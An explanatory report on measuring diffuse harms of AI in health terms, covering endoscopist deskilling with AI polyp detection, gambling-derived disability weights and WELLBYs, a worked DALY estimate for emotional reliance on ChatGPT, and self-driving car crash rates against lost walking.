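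The answer could also depend on how detection rates affect later cancers. Pilonis and colleagues found that among doctors with detection rates below 26%, those who improved had patients with fewer later cancers than those who did not (31.8 versus 40.7 per 100,000 a year). Above 26%, improvement made no detectable difference. On that evidence, raising a doctor's rate from 28.4% to 36.5% prevents no cancers, while letting it fall to 22.4% causes some, so the net effect is harmful even if the AI is rarely off. In the Californian data, however, the benefits continue above 40%. An evaluator should therefore calculate the result separately for doctors who start with low and high rates. Those who start low could benefit from AI under either set of data.

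Some adenomas are more dangerous than others. AI mostly helps doctors find very small polyps, according to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, and long-term studies have yet to show whether this prevents deaths. If an adenoma found thanks to AI prevented only half as many cancers as one a doctor would have found alone, the threshold in the top row would fall from 57% to 40%. But the adenomas the Polish doctors missed may also have been mostly minor, since their detection of advanced ones held steady. In that case, both the benefit and the loss are smaller than calculated.

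The size of the drop may depend on how often doctors work without AI. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their procedures without it after it was introduced, which gave them plenty of practice. A doctor who works without AI once a month might lose more skill, but would have fewer chances to harm patients because of that loss. An evaluator should measure the drop at several levels of AI use before applying the 6.0-point figure to a hospital where the AI is almost always on.

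### Skills that people can afford to lose

Few people worry that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons why this loss may matter little: calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm. These reasons respectively limit how often the tool is absent or wrong, how many other tasks the lost skill affects, and how much harm each failure does, which together determine the expected harm.

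They argue that language models do not meet these conditions, because the models are not reliably correct and people use them for writing, judgment and critical thinking, which many other tasks require. Improvements in the models weaken the argument about reliability but not the one about breadth, because someone who has stopped thinking critically is also less able to notice when the model is wrong.

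Even arithmetic is only safe to hand over to a calculator at the right age. Liu and colleagues point out that children need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, so a calculator could greatly hinder a ten-year-old's learning even though it does an accountant no harm. When people have yet to learn a skill, the evaluator must also count the later skills that depend on it, which could make the number of affected tasks very large.

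Even in medicine, where the stakes are high, a hospital can decide that some skills matter less than they used to. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist can spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande's group considers this unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. They cite autopilot as a success, but the Polish researchers reply that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

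To preserve those skills, van de Sande and colleagues suggest regular practice with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulation. If the trials measured the AI's benefit accurately, every 1,000 practice procedures on real patients would leave adenomas undetected in at least 81 people who would have benefited from the AI. Hospitals should therefore use simulators if they maintain the skill equally well.

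## Putting a weight on mild harms

To turn a count of mildly affected people into DALYs, an evaluator needs a disability weight for their condition. Chatbot dependence has no established weight. Gambling researchers have argued over a similar problem for a decade, and their published weights for the mildest group range from 0.005 to 0.13 or more.

### Two ways to get a weight

*A framework for indirect elicitation of the public health impact of gambling* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) describes the two main methods for weighting health states. In direct elicitation, people judge a written description of a health state. They may say which of two described conditions is worse, the method the Global Burden of Disease study mostly used for its 2013 weights. Or they may say how much life they would give up to avoid a condition, which is called a time trade-off. Someone who thinks nine years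 in full health are as good as ten years with the condition would give up a tenth of the time, which implies a weight of 0.1.

The raters are often members of the public, because the public has to live with health policy. But they may struggle to imagine a condition they have never had, and they have to trust that the condition caused everything in the description.

In indirect elicitation, researchers ask people with and without the condition about their own health, rather than asking anyone to judge the condition itself. They then convert the answers into health utility, a score on which 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. If affected people average 0.75 and otherwise similar people average 0.80, the weight is 0.05.

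It is difficult to make the two groups otherwise similar. Researchers estimate each person's chance of having the condition from characteristics such as age, sex and income, and use these estimates to match or reweight the groups. They then adjust for other illnesses, so that they don't blame gambling for the effects of drinking.

The weights of two conditions in the same person can't simply be added. Severe alcohol use disorder has a weight of 0.57, and an early estimate for problem gambling was 0.46. Their sum is 1.03, which is more than the weight of 1 given to death. The usual correction has the same form as the formula for combining attributable fractions, and gives 1 − (1 − 0.57) × (1 − 0.46) = 0.77. An evaluator would need the same correction for someone who is dependent on a chatbot and depressed.

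### What exists for AI

Raters need a defined state to judge, and researchers have not yet defined one for dependence on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses an eight-item scale, with each item rated from 1 to 7 and no clinical cut-off. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* uses the same scale but treats the score as a degree of reliance, not as evidence of addiction. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that it was far too early to add chatbot addiction to the diagnostic manuals because so few systematic studies existed.

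Even a diagnosis would not guarantee a disability weight. Gambling disorder is in both main diagnostic manuals, yet as of 2020 the Global Burden of Disease study did not evaluate it.

Some AI researchers avoid numerical weights. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) ranks the severity ratings of AI incidents without specifying how far apart they are. This avoids false precision, but a ranking alone doesn't show how many mild cases equal a severe one. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) identifies choosing a unit as a more fundamental problem than measuring severity.

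Researchers have some evidence on older digital habits. In *A study on the influence of internet addiction and online interpersonal influences*, young Vietnamese people classed as addicted to the internet had an average health utility of 0.69, compared with 0.75 for the others. The 0.06 gap cannot be used as a weight because the comparison did not adjust for other differences between the groups. In *Is Problematic Internet and Smartphone Use Related to Poorer Quality of Life?*, Masaeli and Billieux (2022) found that problematic use generally went with lower quality of life, but such correlations cannot show which came first. Gambling is a better precedent because researchers have tried both methods on it.

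### The first gambling weights

Gambling surveys often use the Problem Gambling Severity Index. It has nine questions, such as whether people have bet more than they could afford to lose, and each answer scores from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always). A total of 1 or 2 classifies someone as a "low-risk" gambler, 3 to 7 as "moderate-risk", and 8 or more as a "problem gambler". The first two labels are misleading because people in those groups already report some symptoms or consequences of gambling.

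For *Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria* (Browne, Langham and colleagues, 2016), researchers drew up a checklist of 72 possible harms, from reduced savings to bankruptcy. They surveyed gamblers, described the typical experience of each risk group in neutral language, and asked gamblers, other members of the public and experts to judge the descriptions. *A population-level metric for gambling-related harm* (Browne, Greer and colleagues, 2017) gives the weights for the three risk groups as 0.13, 0.29 and 0.44.

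Multiplying these weights by the number of people in each group gave 101,675 healthy years lost in the Australian state of Victoria. Low-risk gamblers accounted for about 50% of the loss, moderate-risk gamblers for 35% and problem gamblers for 15%. So 85% of the harm fell outside the group that treatment services and most research had focused on, which broadly fits Rose's arithmetic.

The weight for low-risk gamblers looks too high. It is close to the Global Burden of Disease weights for moderate anxiety (0.133) and mild depression (0.145), yet a person can enter the low-risk group by answering just one question a single step above "never". Some people in the group may well be that unwell, but the average member probably isn't.

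### Harm or an ordinary choice

Delfabbro and King (2017) objected in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling* that such studies may define harm too broadly and set the threshold of severity too low. They developed the argument with Georgiou in *Opportunity Cost and Gambling* (2020). Everyone who spends an evening or £20 on one thing gives up something else. A person who goes to a football match every week has less time for family and less money for the cinema, but people don't usually describe those losses as harm caused by football.

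They sorted the items on the checklist into three kinds:

| Kind of item | Examples | Is it harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Lower savings, less time with others, less physical activity | Often just a choice |
| Unhealthy priorities | Paying bills late, neglecting children's needs | Probably |
| Worse quality of life | Losing sleep through worry, conflict in a relationship | Yes |

Six of the ten harms that low-risk gamblers reported most often were substitutions. About 21% reported reduced savings and 5% reported less physical activity. Delfabbro and colleagues point out that watching television or playing video games also reduces physical activity. They would keep these items, but count reduced savings only if the person called it at least a moderate problem and clearly linked it to gambling.

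Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, had already replied to the original criticism. Their weights came from raters' judgments of each description as a whole, not from counting items on a checklist, and raters could answer that a description had no effect on quality of life. They argued that this was better than having researchers decide in advance which harms were trivial. They also rejected a threshold between harmed and unharmed people, because harm varies by degree.

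This answers the complaint about counting but only part of the complaint about choice. A rater who reads that someone saves less and sees friends less often learns about the harms of gambling but not the enjoyment. Browne and Rockloff acknowledged that nobody had yet accounted for the benefits, and that stigma or the framing of the questions might have raised the ratings of mild harm. They thought the bias would have to be very large to change their main conclusion.

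In the most extreme case, the true weight for low-risk gamblers is zero. Victoria's total would then fall by half, and moderate-risk gamblers would account for 69% of the remainder. Most harm would still fall outside problem gambling, but low-risk gamblers would no longer suffer the most harm as a group.

A substitution can also signal harm without being harmful itself. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which mild items such as reduced savings predicted severe ones such as social isolation. Gamblers who reported no harms had the same well-being as people who did not gamble, while those who reported even one had lower well-being on average. These findings support keeping the mild items in a questionnaire. They do not show that gambling caused the whole difference in well-being, because unhappy people may also be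 more likely to blame gambling for their problems.

### What gamblers report about their own health

Indirect elicitation avoids several of these problems. Gamblers do not have to say how gambling affected them, and if they enjoy it enough to feel better, their answers should reflect that. Browne and other colleagues used this method in *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility* (2022), a study of 2,603 Australian gamblers. They measured health utility with the SF-6D, a questionnaire that covers physical functioning, limits on daily roles, social functioning, pain, mental health and vitality.

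The estimated losses were 0.005 for low-risk gamblers, 0.051 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.099 for problem gamblers. The low-risk estimate was not statistically significant. Its standard error was 0.006, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 0.007 to a loss of about 0.017. Gamblers below the problem category still accounted for about two thirds of the total harm, but most of that share now came from the moderate-risk group.

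The researchers put the total for Victoria at 19,700 DALYs a year, about a fifth of the earlier figure. Even this may be too high, because they seem to have multiplied the percentage of gamblers in each category by the state's whole adult population, including people who do not gamble. If this is a mistake, it does not affect each group's share of the harm.

The researchers also sorted the same people using the Short Gambling Harms Screen, a list of ten yes-or-no questions about harm. The mildest group had a statistically significant loss of 0.020. It accounted for 42% of the total, compared with about a seventh under the severity index, though the total hardly changed. So the share of harm that looks mild depends on who is classified as mildly harmed, even with the same people and the same health questionnaire.

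An English study then found no significant loss in any group. Moore, Pryce and Squires (2024), in *The association between health-related quality of life and problem gambling severity*, used a national survey of 6,810 people, but only 236 scored above zero on the severity index. They matched these with 236 others, and the matched sample had just 23 problem gamblers. After dropping people with missing answers, they had 442 people for the adjusted analysis.

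| Risk group | Australian estimate | English estimate | English 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.005 | 0.030 | −0.009 to 0.069 |
| Moderate-risk | 0.051 | 0.052 | −0.007 to 0.111 |
| Problem gambling | 0.099 | 0.051 | −0.033 to 0.135 |

All figures are losses of health utility, so a negative number means better health. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. Every Australian estimate lies inside the corresponding English interval. The English study is therefore compatible with no harm, with the Australian results, and with rather more harm than was found among low-risk gamblers in Australia. Citing it as evidence that gambling does not affect health would be a mistake.

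### Why the methods disagree

The direct weight for problem gambling is more than four times the indirect one, and for low-risk gambling it is 26 times the indirect one. Part of the gap comes from what each method compares. Raters may judge a gambler's life against perfect health, which few people have. Even the Australian gamblers with no gambling problems averaged about 0.80 on the SF-6D.

The SF-6D also has a minimum score of 0.345. A loss equal to the direct weight of 0.44 would take an average person from 0.80 to 0.36, so the typical problem gambler would have to score close to the minimum. The SF-6D could hardly have reproduced that weight, however bad gambling is. *Benchmarking gambling screens* warns that the sizes of the two kinds of weight are not directly comparable.

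General health questionnaires can also miss this kind of loss. Moore and colleagues used the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Someone whose marriage is failing because of gambling can walk, wash and work as usual, and the EQ-5D has no questions about relationships. The SF-6D does cover social functioning, but neither questionnaire covers debt. The same problem would arise with a chatbot user who has drifted away from friends.

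Moore and colleagues did find that people with more gambling harms scored worse on the anxiety and depression question. This fits the idea that the rest of the questionnaire diluted a real effect, but supports it only weakly. They estimated 25 associations between gambling measures and individual parts of the questionnaire. Only two were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. The other significant association was between moderate-risk gambling and pain, which they attributed to the small sample.

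Adjusting for other illnesses creates a different problem. If gambling makes people depressed, researchers who adjust for depression will remove part of the harm they are trying to measure. Without the adjustment, they will blame gambling for too much harm if depressed people are more likely to gamble. In the Australian study, adjusting for other illnesses and personal characteristics reduced the estimated loss for problem gamblers from 0.137 to 0.099. The true effect could lie between these figures, or outside them if the researchers missed an important difference between the groups.

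A single survey cannot resolve this because it does not show which condition came first. For chatbots, an evaluator should measure depression before people start using the product heavily and adjust for that measurement. Depression that develops later may be part of the harm. An evaluator who has only one survey should publish the result with and without the adjustment.

### The mildest weight can decide the total

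An evaluator can see how much these disagreements matter by applying every set of weights to the same population. Of every 1,000 gamblers in the Victorian data, 97 are at low risk, 35 are at moderate risk and 11 are problem gamblers. The table also includes Moayeri's earlier indirect study of 15,144 Australians, which found larger losses than the 2022 study and adjusted less fully for other illnesses.

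| Weights used | Low-risk | Moderate-risk | Problem | Healthy years lost per 1,000 gamblers a year | Share from low-risk gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, Australia | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 27.6 | 46% |
| Indirect, Moayeri | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.181 | 6.9 | 42% |
| Indirect, Australia 2022 | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.099 | 3.4 | 14% |
| Indirect, England 2024 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 5.3 | 55% |

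The total varies eightfold, although the number of gamblers in each group stays the same. In all four rows, people who are not problem gamblers bear most of the harm, so that conclusion is fairly robust. The share borne by low-risk gamblers is not settled, ranging from a seventh to more than half.

The low-risk weight matters so much because it applies to the largest group. With the 2022 weights, moderate-risk and problem gamblers together lose 2.9 healthy years. That is the whole total if the low-risk weight is zero, but the total doubles if the weight is 0.030. Many studies, including the English one, cannot detect a difference as small as 0.030.

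An evaluator can calculate the weight at which the mildest group accounts for half of all the harm:

threshold weight = harm in all other groups / number of people in the mildest group

For these gamblers, the threshold is 2.9 / 97, or about 0.030. Plausible weights lie on both sides of it, so nobody can yet say whether mild or serious cases matter more in total.

Analysts should report several totals, each using a different weight for the mildest state. One total should use a weight of zero, because the loss may not be real. The others should use an indirect estimate, the upper end of its confidence interval, and a direct estimate if there is one. Averaging the weights into a single figure would hide the disagreement between them, and leaving out the mild group because its weight is "not significant" would set that weight to zero without saying so.

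Anyone who borrows gambling weights for AI should widen the range further. Gambling does most of its damage through lost money, while a chatbot subscription is cheap, so a mildly dependent chatbot user may lose less health than a low-risk gambler. But a companion chatbot may take up more of a person's time and attention than an occasional bet. Researchers could replace the borrowed weights fairly cheaply by adding a health questionnaire to a large survey of chatbot use. They could then estimate how much health utility changes with each extra point on a dependence scale, without first defining a cut-off for dependence.

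### Counting losses that are not ill health

Someone who sees less of their friends may be less happy without being ill. For such losses, an evaluator can use the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year:

WELLBYs = people affected × change in life satisfaction × years

If a product lowered the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for six months, the loss would be 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100 WELLBYs.

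The British Treasury allows WELLBYs in appraisals of public policy. The background paper to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* recommends a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY. OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* gives the range as £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. The lower figure is meant to be as consistent as possible with the value the Treasury already placed on a year of healthy life, and the upper comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. At the central value, the 100 WELLBYs in the example are worth £1.3 million.

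WELLBYs suit some of the AI evidence better than DALYs. The French trial of daily personal conversations with AI measured life satisfaction, so an evaluator would not have to guess how many people had become ill. The evaluator would still need to know the change in points on the right scale and roughly how long it lasted. People's ratings of their life satisfaction should also reflect what they enjoy about a product, which partly addresses Delfabbro and King's objection.

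The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) explains that the WELLBY method treats every person and every point on the scale as equally valuable. A fall from 9 to 8 counts as much as a fall from 3 to 2. If ten million users each lost 0.01 points for a year, the total would be 100,000 WELLBYs, or £1.3 billion, though no user would notice the change and few trials could detect it. Evaluators should therefore report the average change and its confidence interval as well as the total.

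Converting other measures into WELLBYs adds more guesswork. The Unjournal, which organises evaluations of research, describes a dispute over StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression. Analysts estimate the charity's benefits by using correlations to convert changes in PHQ-9 depression scores into changes in life satisfaction, then extrapolating the effect beyond the last follow-up. The Happier Lives Institute estimated a benefit of about 40 WELLBYs per $1,000. GiveWell, which also assesses charities, had objected to both steps and worried that people might report feeling better because they thought they were supposed to. Anyone who used loneliness scores to estimate a chatbot's effect in WELLBYs would face the same objections.

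WELLBYs and DALYs for the same harm should not be added together, because depression reduces both health and life satisfaction. It is safer to calculate the whole effect in each unit and show the two results separately.

### What neither unit counts

A person can be healthy and satisfied and still have lost something important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses emotional dependence on chatbots and effects on mental health as matters of human autonomy, partly because mental health affects people's ability to hold accurate beliefs and act on their values. Suppose someone lets a chatbot decide whom to date, what to study and how to vote, and is delighted with the results. Measures of health and satisfaction would show no loss. If the chatbot has also persuaded them that this is a sensible way to live, asking them may not reveal one either.

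Sharma and colleagues' search for users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted has a similar gap. It would miss users who never came to see the message as out of character. An evaluator could instead ask people to make a decision before consulting the chatbot and again some weeks later, or count how many decisions they no longer make without it. The results would be measured in decisions, not years, and there is no agreed way to convert between them.

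Other losses are missing because researchers didn't survey the people who suffered them. The 2016 Victorian report estimated that 13.8% of gambling harm fell on people other than the gambler, but the 2022 study measured only gamblers' current health, so it left out harm to others and problems that continue after someone stops gambling. Both units can include a partner's loneliness or a child's anxiety only if researchers survey the partner and the child.

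## A worked estimate for emotional reliance on a chatbot

An evaluator can estimate the harm from emotional reliance by multiplying the number of reliant users by the health each of them loses, then by the share of that loss the chatbot causes. Nobody knows any of these figures well for ChatGPT, so the calculation below illustrates the method rather than estimating the harm ChatGPT actually does.

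### From users to healthy years

The count starts from OpenAI's October 2025 figures, under which about 1.2 million people, or 0.15% of 800 million weekly users, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. If that number holds in every week of the year, and each flagged person is unwell for the whole week, the total is 1.2 million person-years. The lowest and highest of the four weights for low-risk gamblers then give:

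1,200,000 × 0.005 = 6,000 YLD

1,200,000 × 0.13 = 156,000 YLD

The higher total may apply a weight meant for severe cases to a count that includes milder ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's 0.15% in a passage on pathological dependence, which it describes in terms of craving, unhealthy submission and persistent negative feelings. Many people with "potentially heightened" attachment probably have none of these symptoms. If one flagged user in ten had them, the weight of 0.13 would apply to 120,000 people, and the loss would be 15,600 YLD.

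### The chatbot's share of the loss

Some reliant users would be just as unwell without ChatGPT. Epidemiologists usually deal with this problem by calculating an attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = *p*(*RR* − 1) / [1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)]

Here *p* is the share of the population exposed and *RR* is the relative risk. Morton Levin introduced the formula in 1953. *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* describes it as separating the cases expected anyway from the excess among exposed people.

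The formula suits an outcome that is common with or without the exposure, such as depression. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people, of whom 10.3% used AI daily. Among daily users, 32.0% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of the others. Of 1,000 such adults, 103 would be daily users, and about 33 of those would have symptoms. At the others' rate, about 27 would. The excess is about six of the 265 cases among all 1,000 adults, or 2.4%. The formula gives the same answer with *p* = 0.103 and *RR* = 32.0/25.9.

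Adjusting for age, income and other characteristics lowers the figure a little. The survey's adjusted odds ratio was 1.29, but odds ratios exaggerate relative risks when an outcome is this common. The corresponding relative risk is about 1.20, which gives an attributable fraction of 2.0%.

Levin's formula can still be slightly wrong after that adjustment. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction*, show why with an invented population in which inactive people are more likely to have high blood pressure and also more likely to fall ill for other reasons. High blood pressure causes 20% of the disease, but Levin's formula gives 18.4%. An alternative by Miettinen gives the right answer:

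attributable fraction = share of cases who are exposed × (*RR* − 1) / *RR*

The Global Burden of Disease study uses Levin's version anyway, because researchers publish the share of a population that is exposed more often than the share of cases that are exposed. In the AI survey, 12.5% of people with symptoms were daily users, so Miettinen's formula gives 2.1%, almost the same as Levin's.

A much bigger problem is that neither formula can show that AI use causes the symptoms. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit equally well with the symptoms leading people to use AI. Unless AI use causes the symptoms, the 2% is not an attributable fraction.

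For the reliant ChatGPT users, using a causal share directly is simpler. Everyone in the count is exposed, so *p* is 1 and Levin's formula reduces to (*RR* − 1) / *RR*. A causal share of 10% means that these users are 1.11 times as likely to be unwell as they would be without the chatbot, and a share of 50% means they are twice as likely. No study has measured this share. The trials suggest that ordinary AI use makes people slightly lonelier, but not that it commonly makes them ill, so the evaluator has to include 0% among the possible values.

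To compare the results with an acute harm, the evaluator can convert them into deaths. IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table* uses the lowest death rates observed at each age in places with more than five million people. Under this table, someone who dies at 20 loses about 70 years of life.

| Causal share | YLD at weight 0.005 | Equivalent deaths at age 20 | YLD at weight 0.13 | Equivalent deaths at age 20 |
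|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 600 | 9 | 15,600 | 223 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 43 | 78,000 | 1,114 |

The weight of 0.005 comes from a study that already tried to remove the effects of other causes. If researchers derive a chatbot weight the same way, also multiplying it by a causal share could discount the harm twice.

### Which input matters most

The evaluator can find which input matters most by starting from one set of values and changing them one at a time. The starting values here are a weight of 0.03, which two of the gambling studies found for low-risk gamblers, and a causal share of 10%. These give 3,600 YLD.

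| Input | Starting value | Range tried | YLD a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal share | 10% | 0% to 50% | 0 to 18,000 |
| Disability weight | 0.03 | 0.005 to 0.13 | 600 to 15,600 |
| Reliant users at any time | 1.2 million | 0.4 to 2.4 million | 1,200 to 7,200 |
| Days unwell in a flagged week | 7 | 1 to 7 | 510 to 3,600 |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT | 800 million | 800 million to 1 billion | 3,600 to 4,500 |

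The range for reliant users is invented. It allows for two thirds of flagged users being false alarms, or for the detection system missing half of real cases.

The causal share matters most because if it is zero, there is no harm. If evaluators could rule out values below 10%, the causal share would change the total only fivefold, and the weight would matter more because it changes the total 26-fold. The number of weekly users is the easiest input to update and makes the least difference. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts that number above 1 billion, which raises the total by only a quarter if the share of reliant users has stayed the same.

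### A tiny effect on many more people

So far the calculation has ignored people who confide in ChatGPT without showing signs of reliance. This group could be large. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health, and an estimate by Anthropic that 2.9% of Claude conversations are for purposes such as emotional support, advice and companionship. If 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 80 million people, have such conversations, and each loses 0.0005 of a healthy year (a little over four hours) as a result, the total loss is 80,000,000 × 0.0005 = 40,000 YLD, 11 times the starting total for reliant users.

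The two groups lose the same total when the effect on each of the 80 million is 3,600 / 80,000,000 = 0.000045 of a year, or about 24 minutes. No trial could detect an effect that small, because it would need about 350 million participants by the usual rule for trial size, if health utility scores have a standard deviation of 0.15.

The depression survey leads to a similar result. Among a million adults like those surveyed, about 265,000 would have at least moderate symptoms. If daily AI use caused 2% of those cases, it would account for 5,300 people. At OpenAI's rate, only 1,500 in a million users would be flagged as reliant, so they might be the smaller part of the problem. But the same team's emulated trial found no worsening among frequent users, which is a good reason not to add those 5,300 people to the total.

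An evaluator should put the 80 million on a separate line, next to the assumed effect per person, so that readers can judge whether four hours a year is believable. They cannot judge this from a total that includes the 40,000 YLD.

### When a benefit changes the sign

Those conversations may also do people good. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented AI companion ended up with better emotional and general well-being than students without one. The Korean news story *I Like You More Than People* (Kim, 2026) reports on a US poll by the Washington Post and Elon University. Half of those who took personal, emotional or social questions to a chatbot said talking to it made them feel better when they were stressed or angry.

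Suppose, then, that half of the 80 million benefit, and that the relief is worth 0.0002 of a healthy year to each, or just under two hours. Setting aside any harm to the other half, the gain is 40,000,000 × 0.0002 = 8,000 healthy years. The overall effect is harmful only if the loss among reliant users is larger:

1,200,000 × disability weight × causal share > 8,000

With a weight of 0.13, the estimated harm outweighs the benefit once the causal share exceeds about 5%. With a weight of 0.005, it never does, because even a causal share of 100% gives only 6,000 YLD. So even if two evaluators agreed about everything else, the one who chose the lower weight would call ChatGPT beneficial on balance, and the one who chose the higher weight would probably call it harmful.

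The benefit also needs a causal share, because people who feel better after a conversation might have felt better after a walk. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, improved mood during conversations did not lead to better emotional health over the month. If only half of the assumed relief is real and lasting, the gain falls to 4,000 years. The net estimate then changes sign at a causal share for the harm of about 2.6% with the higher weight and 67% with the lower weight.

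### Giving a range

Multiplying all the lowest values together, then all the highest, makes the range too wide. For the reliant users alone, with a causal share between 10% and 50%, this gives 200 to 156,000 YLD. The true value would reach either end only if the number of users, the weight and the causal share were all at their lowest or all at their highest.

A simulation gives a more reasonable range. A computer draws a value for each input, multiplies them, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. If the inputs vary independently, and each range covers 95% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the result is about 700 to 42,000 YLD. This simulation assumes that the chatbot does some harm, so the evaluator should state separately that the true figure may be zero. The inputs are unlikely to be fully independent. A stricter definition of reliance would lower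 the number of people counted and raise the weight, so it is better to run the simulation once for each definition.

A single total would hide most of this variation. The average of the four non-zero totals in the table of causal shares is 24,300 YLD, equivalent to about 347 deaths at age 20, but 80% of that average comes from the cell that combines the highest weight with the highest causal share. A newspaper could repeat the figure of 347 deaths without mentioning that the same method also allows for no harm or a net benefit.

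### The measurement that would help most

The causal share and the disability weight are the two most uncertain inputs, but one trial could measure their product, which is the average health a reliant user loses because of the chatbot. Researchers could recruit users who show signs of reliance, randomly assign half to a programme that helps them cut down, and compare the two groups' health utility after several months. A trial of only a few weeks might mostly measure the distress of cutting down.

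With a standard deviation of 0.15 again, about 4,200 participants would be enough to detect a loss of 0.013, which corresponds to 15,600 YLD across all 1.2 million users. If the trial found no difference between the groups, its 95% confidence interval would exclude totals above about 11,000 YLD, which is most of the range up to 78,000. This assumes that the participants had largely stopped relying on the chatbot and were typical of reliant users. OpenAI would need to recruit only about one in 290 of the people it flags in a week.

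## Crashes avoided and walking lost with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the easiest case for measuring an acute failure and a diffuse harm on one scale, because both can end in death. If the cars crash less often than human drivers, they save lives. If they also make car travel cheap and easy, people may walk and cycle less, and some will die earlier of heart disease or diabetes. Researchers have counted crashes on real roads, but almost everything they know about any loss of walking comes from forecasts.

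### What the crash figures compare

The latest independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's driverless taxis drove from 2021 to 2024. The taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes that caused injuries.

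The raw records were hard to compare because driverless car companies had to report even a scrape on the way into a car park, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, allowing for chance alone. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and there was none in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

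Waymo now reports even better results over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, using the first 56.7 million miles.

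The baseline covers everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. It includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison measures improvement over today's traffic rather than over a sober person in a new car. The result also depends heavily on the area chosen. In San Francisco, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90% below the local benchmark of 6.71. Against the Phoenix benchmark of 1.95, the same rate would be only 66% lower.

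Nobody knows yet how much driverless cars reduce deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its cars had about three crashes in that combined category, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Roughly 37,000 people die on American roads each year over some 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or about three deaths per 271 million miles. Even having no deaths over that distance would therefore be weak evidence of the size of the reduction.

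These rates are also per mile driven, and many of those miles are driven without a passenger. According to *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Waymo's cars in California had a passenger for 53.6% of their mileage between August 2023 and December 2025. Carrying someone one mile therefore took almost 1.9 miles of driving. If that person would otherwise have driven their own car, an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile driven becomes a 66% reduction per mile the person travels.

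### How an easier ride could replace a walk

A driverless taxi could cost less than an ordinary one because nobody has to pay a driver. Passengers can read or sleep, so they mind a long journey less. People who are too young, too old or too ill to drive can travel alone, which benefits them but also adds traffic. A ride can reduce walking even when it replaces a train, since most train passengers walk to the station.

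Self-driving cars could also reduce walking gradually, by changing where people live. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Public Health*, Rojas-Rueda, Nieuwenhuijsen and colleagues (2020) point out that people may move farther from work if commuting by car becomes easy. As cities spread out, more trips become too long to walk or cycle. Their review cites models in which driverless cars increase total car mileage by 15% to 59% and reduce walking, cycling and public transport use. If many passengers were willing to share rides, mileage could instead fall by 10% to 25%.

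### A forecast for the San Francisco Bay Area

*Active Transportation and Community Health Impacts of Automated Vehicle Scenarios* (Jaller, Pourrahmani et al., 2020) covers the appraisal stage of a health impact assessment for the Bay Area. The study used a travel model's results as input to the Integrated Transport and Health Impact Model (ITHIM), a set of spreadsheets that converts changes in travel into deaths and disability-adjusted life years (DALYs).

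The travel model simulates the daily trips of the region's residents. Jaller and colleagues assumed that every car was driverless, that roads could carry twice as much traffic, and that driving cost 20% less per mile. They also assumed that passengers would pay 25% less than drivers do to avoid a minute in the car, and that people who could not drive before would start travelling by car. In the simulation, car mileage rose by 10%. Median walking time fell from 8.2 to 7.2 minutes a day, and cycling fell from 0.4 to 0.3 minutes.

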